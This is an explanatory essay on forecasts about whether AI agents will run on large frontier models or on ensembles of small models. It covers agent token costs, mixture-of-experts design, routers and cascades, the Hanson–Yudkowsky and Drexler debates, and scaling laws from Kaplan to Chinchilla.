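# Small-Model Ensembles or Large Frontier Models: Forecasts About AI Agents and How They Have Fared

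## What is being forecast and how to score it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model takes repeated steps toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and reading the results. Developers can build an agent with one very large model for all the work, many small and cheap models that share it, or a large model for the hard parts and small ones for the rest. Arguments about which arrangement would prevail go back to 2008, well before language models could run agents.

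Many of the forecasts contradict each other less than they seem to. One forecaster may mean that the best model will be enormous, another that small models will do most of the routine work, and both can be right. Readers need some vocabulary to tell these claims apart.

### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the usual estimate for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Providers charge by the token, with input (the text that a user or program supplies) priced lower than output (the text that the model generates). Cached input, which the provider has recently processed and stored, costs least. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, lists prices per million tokens of $0.30 for cached input, $3 for fresh input and $15 for output in *Kimi K3* (2026), its announcement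 of the model. Some models also generate long reasoning that the user never sees, which providers bill as output. A lower price per token therefore doesn't guarantee a lower bill, as OpenAI warns customers, because the cheaper model may need far more tokens for the same job.

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. Larger models tend to know more. *JFinBench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.82 between total parameter count and score on Japanese financial certification exams across nine open-weight models. That sample is small, though, and includes clear exceptions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 outscored three models in the trillion-parameter range with about half as many parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher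 than K3 at the same size because of further training.

Size is really two numbers, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. In a mixture of experts, some layers of the network contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router inside the layer scores them for each token and picks the few with the highest scores. The output of the layer is a weighted sum over the chosen set *T*:

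$$y=\sum_{i\in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here *x* is the model's internal representation of the token, *E* is an expert and *g* is the weight that the router gives it. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026), which hosts the model, lists 104 billion active parameters, under 4% of the total. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) explains that total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, while active parameters drive the amount of computation needed to run it. So K3 needs roughly as much arithmetic for each token as a 104-billion-parameter model, but Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips) to serve it.

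Computing work also divides into training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs the finished model on each request. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes two operations per active parameter per token, or about 200 billion per token for K3. Training takes about three times as much per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the same ratio and concludes that a laboratory able to trade one kind of compute against the other should use comparable amounts of both. Forecasts about the largest model are mostly about training budgets, while forecasts about which models do the daily work are about inference.

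### One bug fix, fifty calls

A call is one request to a model, and an agent makes many calls for a single task. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, where the model directs its own steps and tool use, from workflows, where a programmer has fixed the steps in advance. Many commercial "agents" are workflows by that definition, and most forecasts cover both.

*FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, repaired a real bug in Ansible, an open-source automation tool. The agent had identified the right file by its second call. It then spent 27 calls exploring related tests before making its first edit at call 29, and 21 calls after that testing and rechecking the patch. The repair took 50 calls and 2.70 million tokens.

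Most of those tokens were repeats. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the program resends the whole conversation each time, with the latest tool result added at the end. If every call adds *k* tokens, *n* calls process about *kn*²/2 tokens in total. At 2,100 added tokens per call, the total reaches roughly 2.7 million by the fiftieth call. Caching makes the repetition affordable. In one set of Sepidband and colleagues' baseline runs, 98% of tokens were cached input. At Moonshot's prices for K3, 2.7 million input tokens would cost 81 cents if all came from the cache and $8.10 if none did.

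The Ansible case looks fairly typical. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) sorted the rounds of a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent across 500 bug-fixing tasks. The agent spent 30% of its rounds exploring the code, 34% editing and debugging, 17% testing, and the rest on setup and wrapping up. Across the eight models they studied, such tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as an ordinary multi-turn chat about code. Cached input was the largest part of Sonnet's cost in every phase, even though an output token cost around 80 times as much as a cached one.

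Sepidband and colleagues also tried their own design on the same bug. Their agent first plans the repair on a diagram of how the faulty function branches, then edits the code and checks the result against the plan. It fixed the bug in 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens, a third of the calls and a fifth of the tokens. The number of calls therefore depends partly on the software around the model, which matters when someone uses call counts to show which models are winning.

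### The possible arrangements

Reading a test file is much easier than writing a patch, and this difference in difficulty makes the choice of models interesting. The simplest arrangement sends every call to one large model, regardless of difficulty.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, or of several runs of one model, into a single result. It can do this by a plain vote or by a more elaborate method. *SWRouter* (2026) describes an earlier system, LLM-Blender, that ranks the candidate answers and then writes a new one from the best of them. Ten small models can easily cost more than one medium-sized model, because every member of an ensemble works on every request.

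Routers and cascades are meant to avoid the cost of running every model on every request. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) defines a router as a component that examines a request and sends it to one model from a pool. A cascade tries a small model first and passes the request to a larger one only if the first answer looks inadequate. If a small call costs *s*, a large call costs *b*, and the cascade rejects a fraction *p* of the small model's answers, the average cost is *s* + *pb*. If a large call costs thirty times as much as a small one, the cascade saves money as long as it rejects fewer than about 97% of the small model's answers. This calculation omits the cost of checking answers and the harm from accepting a bad one, which is usually the bigger concern.

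Some systems don't need a router because the program already knows what kind of call comes next. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, studied a home-automation agent with five fixed kinds of call, from classifying a request to writing code, and simply assigned a model to each kind. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general models available at a given date.)

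In the last arrangement, a large model directs small ones. Anthropic describes the general pattern, in which a central model, the orchestrator, breaks a task into parts, delegates them to worker models and assembles the results. The orchestrator can be far larger than the workers but need not be, and ordinary program code can hand out the parts instead of a model.

A mixture of experts counts as one model, though its name regularly causes confusion because it suggests a committee of specialists. Its routers sit inside the network and choose experts for every token at every mixture-of-experts layer, so the tokens of one sentence pass through many experts, and no expert can answer a request alone. By contrast, the routers that Moslem and Kelleher survey are separate from the models they choose among, and each of those models is complete and independently trained.

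The experts don't specialize by subject either. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) took the 20 text features that best predicted when each expert would switch on and grouped them by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, its features would fall into one group. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, the average expert's features fell into 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 under random assignment. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) found more coherent experts, but the jobs it identified were very narrow, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The two papers disagree about how coherent an expert is, but neither found experts that specialize in whole subjects such as biology or law.

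The model in *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) is a borderline case. The researchers trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety separately from a common 7-billion-parameter model, merged them with a copy of the original, averaged the layers that all the experts share, and trained a router on top. The result scored 49.1 across seven categories of test, between two versions of retraining the whole model (47.8 and 50.5). It was developed like a team, and a developer can replace one expert without retraining the others. Once merged, though, it runs as one network with shared layers and a choice of experts for each token, so it counts as one model too.

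The second confusion is mistaking many copies of a large model for an ensemble of small ones. Moonshot AI reports an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events in which more than 20 subagents worked at once, and presents all of it as the work of K3. These subagents are a team, and also an ensemble if the program combines their answers, but each is a run of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. The team's success is therefore evidence for dividing up work, not for using small models. Ten runs of a single 4-billion-parameter model, with the answer chosen by vote, would be a small-model ensemble.

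### Four meanings of "dominate"

A claim that large or small models will dominate can refer to any of four things:

1. the size of the most capable model available;
2. the share of calls that each kind of model handles;
3. the share of spending that each kind receives;
4. which model makes the decisions, meaning that it divides up the task, chooses the next step and accepts or rejects the results.

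The answers can differ widely. Suppose an agent books a trip in 100 model calls. A large model handles ten of them, turning the traveller's request into a plan, comparing the final itineraries and approving the payment. A small model handles the other 90, reading search results, copying out prices and departure times, and filling in forms. Every call uses 10,000 tokens, at a flat price of $0.10 per million tokens for the small model and $3 per million for the large one.

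| | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls | 90 (90%) | 10 (10%) |
| Tokens | 900,000 (90%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| Spending | $0.09 (23%) | $0.30 (77%) |
| Decisions | carries out assigned steps | plans, chooses, approves |

The small model wins nine calls in ten and the large model takes more than three-quarters of the money. In general, if small models handle a fraction *f* of the calls and a large call costs *r* times as much as a small one, the large model's share of spending is

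$$\frac{(1-f)\,r}{f+(1-f)\,r}$$

which passes one half as soon as *r* exceeds *f*/(1−*f*). At 90% of calls, that means a price ratio of nine. At 99% the ratio would have to be 99.

Each of the four measures has problems. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so the first often relies on estimates. Spending can be high on a step for reasons that have little to do with its difficulty. When Kasnesis and colleagues ran every call of their home-automation system on paid models, the step that turns a request into device commands accounted for 81% of the spending, because each prompt for that step included the full list of devices in the building, about 28,000 tokens. A locally run 12-billion-parameter model, slightly above the usual size limit for a small model, got 95.7% of those cases right, compared with 99.1% for the much more expensive Claude Sonnet 5. So a large model's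 share of spending may partly reflect a builder's habit of using one model for everything. The comparison treats local calls as free, which leaves out the cost of hardware and electricity.

Decisions are the hardest to measure. In the same system, a call limited to ten tokens sorts each incoming request and so determines which part of the program runs next. That is a decision of sorts, and a small model can make it, but if every such decision counted, small models would direct nearly everything. A more useful test is which model breaks up an open-ended task and can overrule another model's work. In a strict workflow there may be no such model, because a programmer made those choices beforehand.

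### Scoring a forecast

Scoring starts with a record of the forecast's exact wording, the date it was made, the measure it refers to (one of the four above, where possible) and its deadline. The wording has to be the original because later retellings tend to shift toward what actually happened. If a forecast makes several claims, each gets its own score, based only on evidence about the measure it refers to, so a count of calls can't support a claim about spending.

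Each forecast gets one of five marks: right, wrong, right for a limited time, not yet due, or too vague to score. A forecast is "right for a limited time" if it held for a while and then failed, like a prediction in 2000 that mobile phones would keep shrinking. It is "not yet due" if the claim is clear but its deadline lies ahead, and "too vague to score" if it lacks a usable measure or deadline. This last mark applies only to the wording, and the argument behind a vague forecast may be excellent.

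*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), an NVIDIA position paper, defines a small model, roughly, as one that runs at practical speed on a consumer device. The claim in its title is too vague to score because it has no date or measure. "The future" could mean most calls, most spending or control of the whole system, in any year. The paper also makes narrower claims that are specific enough to compare with cost data, such as that small models are more economical for "the vast majority" of uses in agents.

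NVIDIA sells the chips that run AI models, and the paper's evidence includes NVIDIA's own small models, Nemotron-H and Hymba. Most other forecasters also have a stake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to large models, and start-ups that sell routers depend on customers using many models. These interests are a good reason to look harder at a forecaster's choice of evidence, but the score still depends on what happened by the deadline.

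## 2008 to 2019: one general system or many specialised services

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about how advanced AI would arrive. They debated it again in person in 2011 and published the whole exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a single AI improving itself so quickly that it leaves the rest of the world behind, perhaps within weeks.

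Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson made a forecast about large or small language models in 2008, because nobody could yet run an agent on one. But their disagreement about speed came from different views of what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights, built into one system, could be enough. Hanson expected ability to come from an enormous stock of knowledge and small improvements, spread over many systems and many builders.

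### Architecture and content

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which develops tools that help improve one another and keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools to speed up its own work and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He likewise expected a mind's content (its accumulated knowledge and skills) to matter much more than its architecture (its general design).

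Yudkowsky emphasised architecture, and much of his evidence came from comparing humans with chimpanzees. Their brains have much the same parts, he argued, yet only humans built a technological civilisation, so a fairly small change in design can have an enormous effect. He also saw little sign that intelligence is made of many separate pieces. A body has one big heart instead of a hundred little ones, he said in 2011, and the mind looked to him like a few major systems working together. Hanson replied that culture set humans apart, because language let people pass on what they had learned, and this knowledge kept growing without any great improvement in the design of the brain.

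Yudkowsky's other argument was about feedback. Someone who spends the interest on a bond each year receives the same amount every time, while someone who reinvests it earns interest on the interest. If *y* is total gains and *m* is a constant rate, the two cases are

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=m \;\Rightarrow\; y=y_0+mt \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=my \;\Rightarrow\; y=y_0e^{mt}$$

Yudkowsky compared an AI redesigning itself to reinvestment, because each improvement also improves the designer. He meant this as a rough analogy and didn't claim to have the real equation. Hanson answered that economies are already full of such feedback loops. For example, a larger population produces more inventions, and cheaper transport allows larger and more efficient industries. Diminishing returns usually limit these loops, and none has ever led to one firm controlling the world.

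The 2011 audience was also divided, favouring Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided.

### How the 2008 arguments have held up

The review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written after the release of GPT-4, goes through the book prediction by prediction and puts Hanson slightly ahead.

Hardware is the clearest case. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as clever as a human's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even one from 1996. Hanson wrote in 2011 that most AI successes come when computing becomes cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously". AlexNet, an image-recognition network, appeared a year later. Its developers wrote it for graphics chips so that they could make it far bigger than earlier networks. From 2012 to 2020, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computation used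 for machine-learning runs doubled about every six months. Hanson was right on this point. Yudkowsky's desktop mind may still be possible in principle, but nobody got to capable AI that way.

They also disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they learned, which matters if the work is to be spread over many of them. Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI projects of 2008 had incompatible designs. He thought even two copies of one design would store the idea of an apple in different internal languages if each had learned about apples separately. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most technologies once people find out what works. They did converge, largely on one kind of neural network, the transformer, and an improvement to it now helps with speech and images as well as text. The reviewer therefore gives Hanson the point. Some readers objected in the comments that developers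 still can't transfer knowledge from one language model to another, and mostly retrain instead. That seems a fair correction, because although designs spread easily between laboratories, learned knowledge mostly doesn't unless one model trains on another's output.

Hanson's worst judgement was that Cyc, a project to type common knowledge into a computer by hand as logical statements, was promising. It was the purest attempt to build general ability piece by piece. Yudkowsky thought it close to worthless, and proposed replacing every English name in the database with a random string to see what the system could still do. Cyc now has about 25 million logical statements, but the attempt failed, and modern language models work without them.

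Hanson was still right that content matters, although language models acquire it in bulk, by applying a general learning method to a large share of everything people have written. Yudkowsky's best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games. But Go is a self-contained game with fixed rules, and DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started.

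Yudkowsky did better on generality. He argued that an AI able to replace a person at something like biology research could also learn many other jobs. He later said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was simpler and more general than even he had argued for. The reviewer in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* looked for a clear prediction in the book that simple designs would generalise widely, but found none. One commenter still credited Yudkowsky on very general architectures, and Hanson on computing power and huge capital investment, which seems about right. The foom forecast has no date, so it is too vague to score.

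### Drexler's services

In January 2019, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for many specialised systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). He proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to a single agent that has its own goals and can rewrite itself, which is the form many writers on AI risk assumed general intelligence would take.

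He defines a service as a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. A translator provides a service, and so does the component that spots pedestrians for a self-driving car. The definition leaves open what kind of system performs the task.

Services combine in layers. One that designs aircraft might call on narrower services for aerodynamics, materials and cost, and each of those might call on others. The difficulty is finding the right service for each task, and Drexler suggested a method that neural networks already used. The system turns the task into a list of numbers, *q*, that records its nature: vision or language, city street or desert, fast answer or careful one. Every service has a list of its own, *k*, learned so that services suited to a task have similar numbers. The system then picks the service with the highest similarity:

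$$\text{similarity}(q,k)=\frac{q\cdot k}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}$$

The value is close to 1 when the lists point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Searching millions of lists was already practical. Drexler cites an algorithm that could find the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million in milliseconds.

The system described so far is a router, but Drexler added a way to handle tasks that no existing service covers. He pictured services as tiles on a map of all possible tasks, with larger tiles for more general services. A task that falls in a gap between the tiles goes to a slower kind of service that trains a new model for it, and if that fails, to a still slower one that does AI research. His case for general ability depends on this step. If general intelligence means being able to learn an indefinitely wide range of tasks, then a collection of services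 that can build new services has it, even if no single service does.

Drexler saw agents as one product among others. He expected people to want AI systems that plan and act, and thought AI development services could supply such systems for bounded tasks. But customers pay for results such as a finished design or a safe drive, and he saw little for them to gain from having one self-modifying agent provide them all. Separate services also have a safety advantage, because developers can test each component alone and have independent systems criticise one another's proposals. He still expected someone to build an all-purpose agent unless actively prevented, because people had dreamed of it for so long.

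Drexler's main evidence was the division of labour. Companies employ separate chemists and accountants because the two jobs share little knowledge, and he thought machines would specialise for the same reason. But people also specialise because they rarely have time to learn both jobs, whereas a large model can learn both in one training run. Drexler granted that human limits play a part, but saw little benefit in merging such different work even if those limits were removed.

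He also cited a 2017 translation system that used a mixture of experts, in which the experts had come to handle different aspects of language without being assigned to them. The example supports specialisation, but only within a single model.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), published a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson". His argument tends to favour one general system over the specialised services Drexler described, though he wasn't responding to Drexler.

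Sutton described a pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying, but progress then levels off. Eventually a more general method that can use much more computation overtakes it. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones such as edges and shapes.

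Sutton's reason was that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount available were fixed. With a fixed amount, adding human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep using it.

Sutton's and Drexler's views are largely compatible. Sutton objected to knowledge that people put in by hand, and Drexler expected machine learning to produce most services. A network trained only to translate, on a vast amount of text, fits both views. But Sutton's lesson gives a reason to doubt the boundaries between services. Splitting a problem into vision, language and planning is itself a human idea about how the problem works, and one network trained on everything may find a better division or need none. Sutton didn't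 extend his argument to those boundaries. He was right about general methods and computation, but he didn't forecast whether one model or many would do the work.

### What Drexler missed

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 in February 2019, a month after Drexler's report. GPT-2 was an early example of what is now called a foundation model, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks with a little further training or with instructions alone. Critics' main objection to Drexler is that he left this possibility out.

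The charge is mostly about cost. Suppose a general model costs *F* to train and *a* to adapt to each task, while a specialist built from scratch costs *c*. For *N* tasks the general model is cheaper when

$$F+Na<Nc, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad N>\frac{F}{c-a}$$

If the general model costs $1 billion, each adaptation $1 million and each specialist $20 million, the general model is cheaper overall from the 53rd task onwards. A thousand tasks cost $2 billion instead of $20 billion. Few companies can afford the first billion, so a few end up supplying the models everyone else builds on. Specialising afterwards can still save money, because a general model usually costs more to run on each request than a small one adapted to the job.

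Drexler wrongly expected diminishing returns from trying to make one system generalise across the whole of human knowledge, and found it "difficult to imagine" what that could mean. He also listed translation, theorem proving and computer hacking among the services that "will or readily could" run on substantially distinct systems. General models now do all three, though "readily could" claims only that separate systems were possible.

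Other critics in 2023 went further and argued that AI was moving towards unified systems, the opposite of what Drexler had described. Millions of people might be using GPT-4 at once, but every copy had the same parameters, and so the same knowledge and much the same tendencies. Drexler's defenders replied that copies answering separate requests have no common plan, and that each does a limited job for its own user, which is what he meant by a service. This reply holds for GPT-4 as people used it then, but it gives less support to Drexler's safety argument, which needs independent systems to criticise proposals. A copy of the model that wrote a proposal is likely to miss some of the same mistakes.

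Drexler reassessed the report in 2023. He conceded that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, and that language models had shown how one general technology could provide very different ones. General agents also now looked easier to build than he had thought. But he held that his framework still fitted well, because developers were adapting general models to particular roles, and general ability made that easier.

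This reply is reasonable, but it makes the forecast much weaker. If a service can be a role that a general model fills for a few minutes, the framework fits almost any outcome, including one where a single model does everything. The forecast is then only about how people organise the work.

### Many workers, few models

That claim has held up well. Many agent systems of 2026 look from the outside much like Drexler's layers of services, with an orchestrator, workers with limited tasks, and others that check the results. Their models also match his separation of learning from use, since the parameters normally stay fixed during use and change only when the developer trains a new version.

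Most of these systems run on a few general models. Moonshot AI's gravitational-wave analysis, which used Kimi K3 for every subagent, is typical. The home-automation agent that uses a different model for each kind of call is closer to Drexler's original idea. Drexler scores "right" on the division of work into bounded tasks and "wrong" on separate specialised systems.

Drexler's claim that all-purpose agents offer "no compelling value" is too vague to score, because he gave no date or measure for it. He was also writing about agents that rewrite themselves, and he counted coordination as one more service, so an orchestrator doesn't refute the claim.

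A worker's role is often little more than a set of instructions, so a developer can try a cheaper model in that role without redesigning the whole system. Neither Drexler nor Sutton tried to estimate how large the general model behind the roles would need to be.

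## 2020 to 2022: scaling laws and the forecast of ever larger models

In January 2020, a team from OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published measurements that made such an estimate possible. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, then measured how well each model predicted text it hadn't seen.

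Their measure was the loss. Before each token, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. The loss is 2.3 if the model always gives the right token a 10% chance, and 0.69 if it always gives it a 50% chance.

### The case for spending on size

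The loss followed power laws, curves on which every doubling of an input cuts the loss by the same percentage. For parameters *N*, training tokens *D* and compute *C*, when nothing else was in short supply, the team found

$$L\propto N^{-0.076}\qquad L\propto D^{-0.095}\qquad L\propto C^{-0.050}$$

Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. These gains are small, but the trends held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off. The network's shape had little effect, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40. This helps explain why people came to describe models by parameter count alone.

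A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a large model that reads little text and a small one that reads a lot, because training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

$$C\approx 6ND$$

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with compute, *C*, as *C*^0.73, and the best amount of text only as *C*^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model 5.4 times as large, give it 1.9 times as much text, and end training well before the model stops improving.

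At first glance this contradicts the power laws, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes, because the loss falls faster with data than with parameters. The explanation is in how quickly a single model improves during training. After *S* training steps the loss is roughly

$$L(N,S)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}+\left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

where *N*<sub>c</sub> and *S*<sub>c</sub> are constants. The second term shrinks much faster than the first, so after a fairly short run most of the remaining error comes from the model being too small.

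The three power laws couldn't all hold forever, though. If text grows only as *C*^0.27, the data law lets the loss fall no faster than *C*^−0.026, about half the rate in the compute law. The paper estimated very roughly that the two laws would contradict each other at 10,000 petaflop/s-days (one is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a day). GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, used 3,640. This was an early hint that large models would soon need much more text than the formula predicted.

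### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. It could often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training, which GPT-2 mostly couldn't do. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduces OpenAI's main evidence, a chart showing that average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and rose fastest when the prompt included a few examples.

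OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists eight model sizes from 125 million parameters upwards, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Comparing them shows the effect of size when the amount of training text stays the same. It does not show whether a smaller model trained on more text would have done as well as a larger one.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a bold case for building still larger models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). GPT-3 showed no slowdown in the gains from scale, though Branwen had suspected that they were already tailing off and that going beyond about 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify. The hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that can grow, they can produce more sophisticated abilities just by training larger networks on enough varied data. The networks develop these abilities because they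 are the easiest remaining way to predict the text better.

The argument starts with a model that knows nothing, which needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning that *e* is more common than *z* reduces this to about 5 bits, learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4, and learning to write passable sentences reduces it to about 2. The remaining lessons are harder and come up less often. Choosing correctly between "he" and "she" throughout a text saves less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering that somebody died ten sentences ago saves far less. People need about 0.7 bits per character. Branwen argued that the gap between models and people must consist of things like logic, cause and effect, and understanding what others are thinking, so a model that closed the gap would have had to learn them.

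Branwen wrote that this had long felt like a magic trick, because the necessary text might not exist, or a model might keep memorising facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind. The essay forecast that models with trillions of parameters would be "both possible and useful", and that a scale-up of 100 to 1,000 times would follow. It also estimated that 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would cut the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, but Branwen wrote "I don't know" about what a model with that loss could do.

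The case for ever larger models is weakest in the step from loss to abilities. Scaling curves can be used to forecast a model's loss, but which abilities come with that loss is a guess, and many people were willing to make it. Several participants in a workshop on GPT-3, summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), expected much larger models to keep getting better at learning new skills from a few examples.

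The claim that trillions of parameters would be possible and useful was right, if one counts all the parameters in a mixture of experts. The strong form of the hypothesis, that scale alone is enough, can't be scored, because it is vague and has no date, and because developers soon added other kinds of training, so nobody has tested scale alone.

### Chinchilla

Other laboratories followed GPT-3's approach. AI21 Labs built Jurassic-1 with 178 billion parameters, DeepMind built Gopher with 280 billion, and Microsoft and NVIDIA built Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion. They trained each model on about as much text as GPT-3 or slightly less.

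In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were much too large for the compute used to train them. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best size for a given amount of compute in three ways.

First they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and picked out, for every amount of compute, the run with the lowest loss. Next they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size within each. At every budget the losses formed a valley, with models that were too small on one side and models that had read too little on the other, and the lowest point marked the best size. Finally they fitted a formula to all the results:

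$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss due to the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The second term is the added loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on too little text. The model size that minimises the sum for a fixed value of 6*ND* grows as *C* to the power β/(α+β).

The three exponents for size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, far below the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues found. An exponent of one half means that a developer who doubles a model's parameters should also double its training text.

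The third estimate is the least reliable. Hoffmann and colleagues gave it a range of 0.454 to 0.455, which is remarkably narrow for a few hundred runs and falls outside the range from the valley method. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data and disputed the narrow range. The other two methods support equal growth on their own.

Much of the disagreement with the 2020 result came from how the 2020 team scheduled the size of training steps. During training, a program adjusts the parameters in large steps at first and in smaller steps towards the end, and the small final steps bring the loss down. The 2020 team used the same schedule for nearly all its runs and took some losses from partway through, before the small final steps. Those models looked worse than they would have if their schedules had ended there, which distorted the comparison between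 short and long training. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bends slightly as models grow, which suggests that even their own figures may be too high for very large budgets.

They tested the result using the same amount of compute as Gopher. Their methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters, so they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher, became the usual rule of thumb. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a larger collection of varied tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

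This comparison covered only one pair of large models, and Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), so its smaller size and additional training text may not account for the whole gain. But Chinchilla did better on nearly every test with a quarter as many parameters, which is hard to explain if Gopher was the right size. Chinchilla also needed about a quarter of the computation per token to run. The 20-token rule leaves out that saving because it finds the best model for a given amount of training computation.

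### GPT-3's budget, spent again

GPT-3 shows how much the two rules differ. Its training compute was about

$$6\times(175\times10^{9})\times(300\times10^{9})=3.15\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

where FLOP stands for arithmetic operations. Under the Chinchilla rule *D* = 20*N*, so *C* = 120*N*² and

$$N=\sqrt{\frac{3.15\times10^{23}}{120}}\approx 51\ \text{billion parameters},\qquad D\approx 1\ \text{trillion tokens}$$

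With the compute it used for GPT-3, OpenAI should have trained a model less than a third as large on more than three times as much text. A model with 175 billion parameters would have been justified only with nearly 12 times the compute.

The gap widens as compute grows. The table starts from GPT-3's actual size for the 2020 exponent and from 51 billion parameters for the Chinchilla rule.

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Best size, 2020 exponent | Best size, Chinchilla rule |
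| --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 175 billion | 51 billion |
| 10× | 940 billion | 160 billion |
| 100× | 5 trillion | 510 billion |
| 1,000× | 27 trillion | 1.6 trillion |

Two forecasters could therefore agree about future spending but differ by a factor of 17 about the size of the resulting model. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a trillion-parameter model is unlikely to be the best choice for anyone with less than about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute, some 200 times what Gopher used. Their figures are for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters on each token, so it can have many more in total for the same training compute.

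### The 100-trillion-parameter rumour

The best-known size forecast of these years came from Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip maker Cerebras. In August 2021 he told *Wired* that "from talking to OpenAI" he understood GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and wouldn't be ready for several years. Cerebras was then announcing hardware for models of up to 120 trillion parameters, and VentureBeat (2021) quoted him as saying the industry was already moving past one trillion.

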